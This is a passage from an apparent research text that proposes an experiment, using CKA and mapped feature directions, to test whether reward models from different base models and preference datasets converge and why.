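The missing experiment would vary the base model and the preference data separately. Researchers could take base models from at least three families and train each on several preference datasets that share no prompts, answers or raters. Some of the datasets should be labeled only by people. Training each combination with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. To vary the pretraining seed as well, researchers could use the 15 T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues released, though these are small and old.

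All the reward models would then score the same large set of answers, with many answers per prompt. Before computing CKA, the researchers should subtract the average hidden state for each prompt. Otherwise CKA would mostly reflect how the models separate prompts by topic, which any competent language model does. They should also compute CKA between the base models. If preference training makes models converge, two reward models from different families will have a higher CKA than their base models did.

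Geometry alone wouldn't show that the scores depend on the same information, as the example with accuracy and length illustrates. The researchers could test this by fitting a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's, finding a direction for accuracy in the first model, and mapping it to the second. If adding the mapped direction in a middle layer of the second model raises its score about as much as adding the original does in the first, the two models use the same property in a similar way.

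The pattern of similarity between reward models would help to identify why they agree. If the base models cause the agreement, reward models from one family should resemble each other even when trained on different data. If it comes from the data, models trained on the same dataset should be similar across families. Similarity that remains when neither is shared may mean that the models have learned something about what people value, but they may also have learned a shortcut that occurs in every dataset, such as a preference for longer answers. To tell these apart, the researchers would also need pairs of answers in which the shortcut favours the worse one, newly judged by people who did not label the training data.
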